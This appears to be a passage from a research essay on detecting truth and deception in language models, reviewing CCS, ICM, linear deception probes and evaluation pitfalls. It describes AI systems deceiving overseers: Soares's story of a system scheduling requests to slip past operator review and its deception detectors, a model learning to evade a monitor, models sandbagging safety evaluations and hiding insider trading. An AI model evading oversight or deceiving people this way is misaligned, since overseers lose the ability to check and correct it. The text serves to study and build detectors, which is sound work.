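The "banana" and "shed" experiment used IMDb film reviews, which CCS is supposed to sort into positive and negative. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did well on the ordinary prompts, but after the team added the words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

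In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert and included her opinion of each review, chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough with Chinchilla and the plain T5. With the T5 that had extra training in following instructions, the team had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar result.

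Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might not represent Alice's opinion. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in her opinion and once in the proposed answer, and a probe could detect whether the two words match. Whether they match also reverses between the two statements in a pair, so a probe that tracks this can satisfy the loss as well as one that tracks truth.

They also tried a version in which Alice never gave her opinion of the text being classified. The prompt included examples of her sorting short texts by topic and an explanation that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's likely answer, while the rest mostly gave the right topic. PCA and k-means remained accurate, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5, so this result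 is less general than the other two.

The activations in these experiments still contained information about truth. Probes trained with labels worked well, and in the PCA plots for the film reviews, positive and negative reviews formed subgroups inside the larger "banana" and "shed" groups. In the test with companies, some CCS probes followed Alice and others followed the real topic. If each probe had an even chance of following either, ten probes would include both kinds about 99.8% of the time. But Burns and colleagues train ten probes and keep the one with the lowest loss, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that probe to be the truthful one.

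The results were worse for the plain T5 on a set of topic questions from DBpedia. All the unsupervised methods were close to chance, even though a probe trained with labels could solve the task. A single direction in the activations could capture the correct answer, but it was apparently not prominent enough for any of the unsupervised methods to find.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. PCA does not use the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. CCS may therefore succeed more because it builds contrast pairs than because of the loss that was supposed to identify truth.

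### Listing every truth-like feature

Burns replied to this kind of objection that a language model might consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what is true and what people believe. One could search for all of them by finding one direction with a low loss, then another uncorrelated with it, and so on. Burns expected this to leave perhaps two to eight candidates, and did not think 1,000 would be much harder to choose from.

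This resembles DivDis, with directions in place of heads, and it has the same difficulty with features that usually agree. Suppose people are right about 95% of the questions. If the search first finds "what people believe" and then looks for an uncorrelated direction, the new direction should match people's beliefs on only half of the questions. Truth matches them on 95%, so the search would reject it. A loss like ACE's, which encourages disagreement on at least a small share of examples, would suit this problem better.

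Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and various superstitions. These beliefs can all be as consistent as the truth. They expect that more consistency rules would eliminate distractions such as "banana", but not the beliefs of characters that a powerful model can simulate.

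Burns suggested using questions that no person can answer to distinguish a feature for human belief from a feature for the model's own belief. The human-belief feature should give about even odds, while the model-belief feature should give a confident answer. This might work where people know that they don't know the answer. It would not help with the thief's picture of the diamond, because people who see the footage are confident and wrong. It would also fail to distinguish the model's belief from that of a simulated character who knows more than people do.

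The confidence scores from existing methods are also hard to interpret. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements that have no agreed correct answer. A good method should give the maths solutions scores near the extremes and the value judgements scores near the middle. None of the unsupervised methods did this well with Llama 3.1 70B, although some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones quite accurately.

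Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding a known distraction to the prompts to test whether a method finds the distraction or the truth. They also recommend trying several reasonable prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, instructing Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate. These checks can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still fail on distractions that weren't tested.

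*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by clustering the contrast pairs by their activations and subtracting the averages within each cluster, instead of over the whole data set. If one cluster contains the "banana" pairs and another the "shed" pairs, this removes the difference that the word probe relied on. But if the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, it would remove the sentiment that CCS was meant to find. The method therefore helps only if the most prominent groups in the data reflect unwanted features.

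### Labels that predict one another

A newer method searches for a set of labels rather than a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For examples xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, the score is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I,

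where P is the model's probability for a label, I counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Their example uses four claims: "lying is more harmless than honesty", its reverse, and a similar pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, but only four of these give each claim and its reverse opposite labels. Two of those four treat lying and cheating alike, so that each label helps to predict the others. The model's understanding of "harmless" then favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are the harmless choices. CCS had no such way to tell which end of its direction meant "true".

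The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples, usually eight. It picks another example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions between labels. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls. It can also relabel earlier examples. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

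The experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for the maths task, GSM8K, and one with 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. In Alpaca, the model had to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers. In another task, it had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. The CCS figures use the best layer of the network.

| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
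| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they were individual people's judgements. These results are much stronger than those of CCS. Wen and colleagues also used labels from a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

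On three of the tasks, high accuracy doesn't show whether the model was reporting what is true or what a well-informed person would say, because the two rarely differ. The blog posts are more informative because people guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, which suggests ICM was not just reproducing their answers. But that task involves writing patterns that are common in the model's training text, which may make the answer unusually easy to bring out.

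### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance when run on Llama 70B. The researchers conclude that their method can't bring out a concept unless the concept is salient to the model, meaning that the model readily uses it for the task.

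The test separates salience from simplicity, although ICM can't fairly be blamed for failing to guess a private preference. Looking for one word is about as simple as a rule for judging poems can be, and an ordinary classifier trained on a few hundred labelled pairs would probably learn it. ICM missed the rule because nothing in the model connects a good poem with the sun. A search could miss the honest translator for the same reason if the model does not connect a question such as "Is this true?" with what it has learned.

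Wen and colleagues consider mutual prediction an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy a consistency rule. Mutual prediction does exclude labels that follow no pattern the model can recognise, whereas the CCS loss accepts them. But labels that follow any concept the model recognises from examples can predict one another. Suppose the model assigns each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.95 when the labels follow truth, and 0.97 when they follow political leaning. The log probabilities sum to about −51 for truth and −30 for political leaning, so political leaning scores about 21 higher before the search applies the weight α. With 10,000 examples the gap would be about 208, so more unlabelled data of the same kind would favour the wrong concept more strongly.

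ICM's robustness to wrong starting labels has a similar drawback. Wen and colleagues started some searches on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong, and final accuracy fell only moderately because the search corrected them. The search could also replace correct labels that a person supplied for a concept the model did not favour.

The best theoretical defence of such methods is *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026). It treats ICM, debate and similar techniques as ways to find behaviour that is likely as a whole under the pretrained model, and so has a short description in a code based on that model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best code available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This explains why ICM can work with few or no labels. It also explains the failure with the poems, since a preference for the sun has a long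 description in this code even though people can describe it in a few words.

### When another feature is more salient

Canavan and colleagues tested how features unrelated to correctness affect methods that search for truth without labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem, and added the unrelated features. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how salient the added feature is.

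LIAR, a collection of political statements, needed no additions because it already has separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method sorted the statements by political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many directions found by PCA. In a data set of online comments, most methods labelled toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

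In place of ICM, Canavan and colleagues used a method that repeatedly labels the data, with the model's own earlier labels as examples. In related work, they had found that this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. Its labels followed political leaning on LIAR, but it was the exception on the online comments. ICM might do better, but its scores on TruthfulQA don't show that it would, because that dataset has no obvious feature like political leaning that a method could follow instead of truth.

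Their ensembles also differ from a list that a person can choose from, because each ensemble combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes into a single answer. In one version, each probe's weight depended on how well it did on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Their formula gives a perfect probe about 148 times the weight of one that performs at chance. If one probe in 256 were perfect and the rest performed at chance, the perfect probe would have only about 37% of the total weight. A person who used the same labels to choose the best probe would give it all the weight. The disappointing results are therefore stronger evidence against averaging the candidates than against keeping them separate.

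Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of this kind may go unnoticed. People most need unsupervised methods on tasks they can't label, and on those tasks they can't measure whether the method has found truth or a more salient feature. Training on easy labelled examples avoids part of this problem. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on number comparisons separated malicious computer scripts from safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. With the 8B model, the probe scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when half of its unlabelled training scripts were malicious.

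## Whether deception is a compact category

A language model may represent whether a statement is true without representing, in any one place, whether the model is deceiving someone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that deception is not a simple property that a system's thoughts either have or lack. He called this problem "deep deceptiveness" and illustrated it with a story.

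An AI system is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends experiment instructions to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it has internal detectors that stop any thought resembling the start of a deceptive plan. Training has also rewarded its habit of simplifying its plans and looking for flaws in them. When it does this to a very long list of instructions, it notices that longer lists bring longer delays, and it estimates a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years. The delays actually occur because people read long lists before approving them. The system can't think about how to avoid their review, because that thought would set off a detector.

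One part of the system studies which instructions cause delays, then stalls when its next thoughts match a detector. Another part treats the stall as an ordinary fault and tries a general technique: translating the problem into a graph and searching that for a solution. Some points in the graph stand for the laboratory's operators, and the numbers on the links show how carefully each operator checks. The resulting plan is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen short requests before the long one. Nothing stops this plan, because the detectors have never worked on graphs.

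Soares calls the story unlikely and far too specific. His general point is that if deceiving the operators would serve a system's goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at noticing useful facts can discover it in many ways. Developers can't block them all without also blocking general methods such as looking at a problem from another angle. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, but he thinks solving it takes a much deeper understanding of the system than penalizing deceptive thoughts does.

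He was writing about how to stop a system from deceiving people, while a list of classifiers only has to contain one that recognises deception. The story still matters for this easier task because its detectors are classifiers that had learned to recognise deceptive thoughts in one format and failed when the same plan appeared in another.

Deception would be a compact category if one short rule covered all of it. Typical lies might be easy to detect even if no such rule exists. If the rule does exist, a search might still need labelled examples of deception to find it. Results that support one of these claims often provide little evidence about the others.

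### Counting categories

Soares's readers argued about whether training could teach a system to avoid deception. A pessimistic commenter said that the number of possible categories is combinatorially large, so a learner with a modest amount of data can pick out only a few privileged ones. The commenter doubted that deception was among them, since people can't define it precisely and it depends heavily on context. An optimistic commenter asked whether anybody had made this argument with numbers, and objected that it would rule out machine learning altogether.

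The reply is right about the counting. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to divide a hundred situations into deceptive ones and others. If a learner considers them all equally likely, even 99 labels leave two possible divisions, which differ only on the last situation. But the same is true of cats, poems and prime numbers. The count shows that a learner has to prefer some categories to others, but not where deception falls in that order of preference.

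A preference for short rules is enough to make learning possible, and a standard calculation gives the cost. Suppose a learner picks any rule of at most b bits that fits all its labels. A rule that is wrong more than a share ε of the time fits m randomly chosen labels with a probability of less than e^(−εm). There are fewer than 2^(b+1) rules of that length, so the chance that any of the bad ones survives is at most 2^(b+1) e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

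m = [ (b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / ε.

Learning a 100-bit rule with an error of at most 1% and 95% confidence takes about 7,300 labels, and learning a 10,000-bit rule takes about 690,000. The number of labels grows in proportion to the length of the rule, not the number of possible categories. Deception could therefore be fairly complicated and still be learnable from a large but ordinary data set.

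However, the formula limits only the average error, and only on examples from the same source as the training data. A rule that is right 99% of the time can be wrong about every case of some rare kind. The pessimistic commenter similarly compared learning poetry to drawing a sphere around a rounded solid, and learning deception to drawing one around a very spiky shape, where a learner can capture most of the volume and still miss the spikes.

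The spikes matter more if something is looking for them. Suppose a detector has an independent 99% chance of catching each deceptive plan. A system that considers 500 such plans has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses. Spammers create the same problem for spam filters by rewriting their messages until some get through, but poem classifiers normally don't face it.

### Why poetry was learnable

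The optimistic commenter's best example was poetry, which language models learned to write even though it, like deception, has no precise definition. The pessimist replied that models learned poetry as a by-product of predicting text, without anybody specifying it as a goal. The pessimist also argued that mistakes about poetry are harmless, because if two systems classify an unrhymed paragraph differently, the difference is only a matter of taste, whereas a mistake about deception could become dangerous as a system grows more capable.

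The answer about by-products counts against the pessimist when the task is only to recognise deception. Text on the internet is full of fraud, bluffing, adultery and spies, and a model that predicts it well has to keep track of who knows what and who is hiding it. The pessimist agreed that a system trained on descriptions of deception can produce good examples when asked. But the original argument was about whether the system has a reason to avoid deceiving people itself, and text prediction does not provide one.

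Errors about poetry are harmless, which is a good reason to demand more accuracy for deception but isn't evidence that deception is harder to learn. The pessimist offers the argument about the category's shape as that evidence, but neither commenter offered a measurement of how irregular the boundary is.

The optimist also said that most humans learn not to deceive, although the human genome is too small to encode a very unnatural category. The pessimist replied that genes encode stand-ins such as empathy and a sense of fair exchange, and that these fail all the time. The pessimist's reply seems right, and it suggests that people avoid deception through several overlapping feelings and rules. If so, human behaviour is weak evidence for a single compact rule.

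A third participant was hopeful about a system that actively wanted to be honest. Such a system could use its own intelligence to search its plans for subtle kinds of deception, so its developers wouldn't have to specify the whole boundary between honesty and deception. The pessimist doubted that training would produce this desire, because penalties for deception would at first have to rely on simple signs of it, and the system might come to treat the penalties as obstacles.

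### The natural abstractions hypothesis

The strongest reason to expect deception on a short list is the natural abstractions hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed. It holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, the positions of individual molecules in a box of gas hardly affect anything far away, but the gas's temperature and pressure do. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to use temperature and pressure when predicting the box's effects on its surroundings.

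Deception is plausibly natural in this sense. Knowing that one agent is trying to make another believe something false helps predict what the first agent will say, what it will hide, how it will react to questions and what will happen if somebody finds out. The pattern occurs in card games, wars and marriages, and apparently among some animals. A model that had to learn each case separately would need far more memory than one that learned the general pattern.

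But the hypothesis gives more reason to expect learners to share the core of the concept than its boundary. People's use of the word "deception" also depends on duties and customs. Most would not blame a poker player for bluffing, many accept a polite lie about a present, and a silence that is deceptive in a house seller may be normal in a buyer. A learner could predict a great deal without adopting these distinctions. In terms of Armstrong's contrast between physics and legal equality, causing a false belief belongs with physics, while whether it was wrong is closer to legal equality.

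A natural concept could also be present in a model without applying to the model's own behaviour. Recognising that Iago is deceiving Othello requires a representation of characters in a text. The hypothesis does not guarantee that the same representation becomes active when the model misleads a user.

### Probes for instructed deception

Supervised probes are a direct test of whether typical deception is easy to read from a model's activations. The best-known study is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the study's design and reuses it on a smaller model.

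Each training pair consists of two nearly identical conversations. The system prompt tells the assistant that it is honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the start of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which the assistant could still finish truthfully or falsely. They train the probe only on the activations for this unfinished sentence, which has the same words in both conversations. They hoped that the difference between the two sets of activations would represent the model's intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

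They trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, was the best method for distinguishing deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. According to Bajwa and Poesio, performance was fairly similar when deceptive responses were compared with honest ones. A probe trained on unfinished facts about planets thus had some success in detecting lies about share trading, which is good evidence that different typical lies have something in common inside the model.

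The deceptive examples may have the setting in common. The words of the unfinished sentence are the same in each pair, so the probe can only detect a difference if the activations also carry information from the system prompt. That information could be an intention to deceive, or just a record that the prompt asked for deception.

The simplest kind of probe shows how the two get mixed. It takes the average activations in each class and uses the difference,

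θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

as its direction, where μ⁺ is the average for the deceptive examples and μ⁻ the average for the honest ones. Subtracting removes whatever the two classes share. But suppose an intention to deceive adds a vector u to the activations and an instruction to deceive adds a vector v. In the training pairs the two always occur together, so θ = u + v. If u and v are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3, the probe gives these scores relative to an ordinary honest answer:

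| Conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest answer, no instruction to deceive | 0 |
| Lie, no instruction to deceive | 1 |
| Honest answer despite an instruction to deceive | 9 |
| Lie in line with the instruction | 10 |

This probe would separate the training pairs perfectly and rank a refusal to lie as far more deceptive than an unprompted lie. The lengths are made up, and the problem would disappear if v were small enough. But we can't tell from the training data which case applies, because the intention and the instruction are perfectly correlated there.

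Bajwa and Poesio rely mainly on tests that differ from the training data. They use two for deception, both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are the same in both versions, so whether the answer is a lie depends only on the situation described in the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Each of the 371 scenarios has an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt and question.

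The two tests complement each other. A probe that responds only to the wording of the answer can do no better than chance on AI Liar, and one that responds only to the character or the topic can do no better than chance on Roleplaying. But a probe could do well on both by detecting when an answer contradicts the facts in the prompt, without representing any wish to mislead.

AI Liar is also small. A measured AUROC of 0.80 on 27 lies and 27 honest answers would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12, by a standard formula that treats the examples as independent. With 371 of each, the margin would be about ±0.03.

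Even a very good probe can raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million responses, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 that were not deceptive, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. An engineer could raise the cut-off, but Bajwa and Poesio point out that cut-offs are not comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data, which is one reason they report AUROCs.

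### Features that coincide with deception

The difficulty is not limited to instructions. Many features are more common in collections of deceptive text than in the honest text that researchers compare them with:

| Feature | Honest case that would set off the probe | Deceptive case that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | A sincere mistake | A true answer chosen to mislead |
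| The prompt tells the model to lie | The model refuses and tells the truth | A lie that nobody asked for |
| The model is playing a character | A villain's speech in a story the user requested | A lie in the assistant's own voice |
| The model is uncertain | An honest guess at a hard question | A confident, familiar lie |
| The topic is harmful | An accurate explanation of how fraud works | A lie about whether some software passed its tests |
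| The stakes are high | Truthful advice about a failing dam | A trivial lie about the weather |

One example can have all six features. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to play a trader who has acted on a secret tip, and to hide this from the manager. When the manager asks why the firm bought the shares, the model answers that it relied on public reports. The answer is false, the prompt called for a lie, the model is playing a character, the topic is a crime, and the firm could lose a lot of money. The model's next-word predictions are probably also less certain than usual, because it has to invent an explanation and many would do.

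If a test compares a hundred such answers with a hundred replies to the question "What is the capital of France?", a probe that tracks any one of the six features gets an AUROC of 1. The result can't show which feature a probe tracks, or whether it tracks deception. A better comparison would use the same trader confessing to the manager. The character, topic, stakes and instruction would then be the same on both sides, so probes for those features would fall to 0.5, but a probe for false statements would still get 1.

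High stakes are a realistic example because researchers have also trained probes to detect them. McKenzie and colleagues found that such a probe could perform comparably to language models fine-tuned as monitors while using a tiny fraction of the compute. A search for a deception probe might therefore produce a probe for high stakes instead if its deceptive examples all concern crime and safety.

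Removing one of these features from a data set takes deliberate work. Bajwa and Poesio use a data set for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief rather than giving an accurate answer. In it, a professor states a belief and the model either agrees or disagrees. A probe could do well by detecting agreement, so in 29% of the honest examples the professor is right and the model agrees.

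Having agreement in 29% of the honest examples helps, but less than one might expect. A probe that detects only agreement would rank every sycophantic answer above the other 71% and tie with the 29%. Counting a tie as half a win, its AUROC is 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. From that figure alone, a reader might conclude that the probe had mostly learned sycophancy. An agreement detector would fall to chance only if every honest example contained agreement.

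Earlier work on truth found the same weakness. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones failed on changes as simple as adding "not". Marks and Tegmark, who studied the geometry of truth in language models, suggested that these probes might have found features that only correlated with truth in their training data.

### What counts as an example

A better comparison requires transcripts that somebody can confidently label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not have enough of them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This excludes honest mistakes and statements that a model knows to be false but makes without wanting to mislead anyone.

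Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators through its appearance, which it doesn't choose. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but it does so by instinct. A dog may whine at the door when it just wants to play in the garden, perhaps because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. They want a detector for the poker player's kind of deception, and they warn that it may have little in common internally with reflexive deception.

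Many test cases for deception in language models might be reflexes. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to mislead her. Another model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which approved or rejected them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was a habit of harsher wording rather than a plan, because the training task was so narrow.

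Role play causes a similar ambiguity. Assistants usually avoid deception, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. In MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, one prompt makes the model a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House. If the agent denies that the facility exists, the model could be trying to deceive the user or playing an assigned part that both sides understand. At least two later studies used MASK to evaluate deception detectors, so the detectors' scores depend partly on whether such denials count as deception.

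A prompt can also change what a model believes. Suppose a prompt includes a report that astronomers have made Pluto a planet again, and the model then tells a user that Pluto is a planet. The model may have believed the report, so the fact that it contradicts what it says in other conversations doesn't prove that it is lying. Smith and colleagues report cases in which prompts seem to have changed a model's beliefs this way, so that the supposed lie was better described as honest.

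These problems affect the scores of both good and bad detectors. If a third of the "deceptive" examples in a test are really role play, a perfect detector of strategic deception would be penalized for not flagging them. If it gave them the same score as the honest examples, its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, while a detector that flags all acting and lying would get 1.

### One rule for every kind of deception

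Several definitions agree about ordinary lies and ordinary truthful answers, and come apart in less typical cases:

| Case | Says something it believes is false | Tries to cause a false belief | Somebody comes to believe something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truthful answer | no | no | no |
| Ordinary successful lie | yes | yes | yes |
| Sincere mistake | no | no | yes |
| Novelist writing a liar's dialogue | yes | no | no |
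| True answer chosen to mislead | no | yes | yes |
| Lie that nobody believes | yes | yes | no |
| Stick insect | no | no | yes |
| The laboratory schedule in Soares's story | no | no | possibly |

If the labelled examples come only from the first two rows, three features match every label, and by the earlier count 64 rules fit. A probe that separates these two rows perfectly shows only that typical lies are detectable. The probe could be using any of the three definitions or a mixture of them.

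In Soares's case, which is the most awkward, the system says nothing false, and no part of it represents what the operators believe. It has a number for how carefully each operator checks, and it uses these numbers to find a schedule that gets past them. This arguably isn't strategic deception under Smith and colleagues' definition, so a perfect detector might not flag it, even though the operators would want to know about it. A rule that covered this case would probably have to mention evading oversight, which is a different concept and not obviously a simpler one.

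One way to avoid judging a model's intentions is to look only for statements that it believes are false. Smith and colleagues regard this as useful but insufficient. A system might carry out much of a deceptive plan through omissions and careful timing, though defenders of the approach can argue that a long plan would eventually require lying, so finding no lies would be reassuring. It is also harder to tell what a model believes about its own plans than about the location of Paris.

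Steering experiments also bear on whether deception has a single representation. In these experiments, researchers add a probe's direction to a model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Earlier studies had suggested that logistic regression gives the best detectors, while the difference between class averages gives the best directions for steering. Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on one model and found this pattern for deception and for high stakes. They found the reverse for sycophancy, which they think was partly due to the data.

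In these experiments, the direction that best detects deception differs from the one that best produces it. This is weak evidence against a single compact "deception" variable that a probe could read, because logistic regression gives less weight to noisy directions and so can differ from the difference in averages even when there is only one underlying feature. The experiments also showed that a direction can have different effects on how a model perceives a text and on how it behaves, and that these two measures of steering sometimes contradict each other. This would be expected if recognising deception and deceiving somebody were partly separate in the model.

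### Finding the rule without labelled deception

All of these probes used labels for deception, or at least for an instruction to deceive. Unsupervised searches for truth tend to find whatever is most salient, and there is less evidence about unsupervised searches for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) provides some, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features without labels. An automatic procedure names each feature. Adjusting the features whose names referred to deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying.

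*The Secret Agenda* offers two explanations. The automatic names may describe the features badly, or strategic deception may arise from computations spread over many features. A third possibility is that the features respond to text about deception, such as a discussion of fraud, rather than to the act of deceiving. Only the second explanation implies that deception isn't compact, and these results don't distinguish it from the other two.

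The same tools did better in scenarios about insider trading, where the activations showed some clear patterns. But those responses were sorted by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither. A model can make an illegal trade openly, so the patterns may reflect the decision to trade, which is easier to define and check than deception.

Researchers can also take labels from the written reasoning of current models. Smith and colleagues consider this sound but doubt that it will always be enough. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Developers can instead study a model they have deliberately trained to deceive, though they still have to establish whether it has a deceptive aim or a trained reflex. Cases from real use are less artificial but have other drawbacks.

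The most direct method is the experiment one would run on the dog. If the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it may be responding to what the owner believes. A researcher can likewise change a prompt so that the listener would no longer be fooled, and see whether the model still makes the false statement. Suppose it does so in 60% of runs with a trusting listener and 40% with a suspicious one. About 100 runs of each are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, so a single fairly reliable label requires about 200 runs, plus the work of writing two prompts that differ only in how suspicious the listener is.

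This is far too much work for labelling thousands of training examples, but it may be practical for choosing between heads. An engineer could train several heads on the easily produced instructed pairs, along with unlabelled conversations in which instructions and intentions differ, such as refusals to lie and lies that nobody requested. A handful of carefully tested cases might then be enough to pick a head. One of the heads would still have to respond to intentions, and for the poker player's kind of deception, the unlabelled conversations would have to contain some real examples, even if nobody knew which ones they were.
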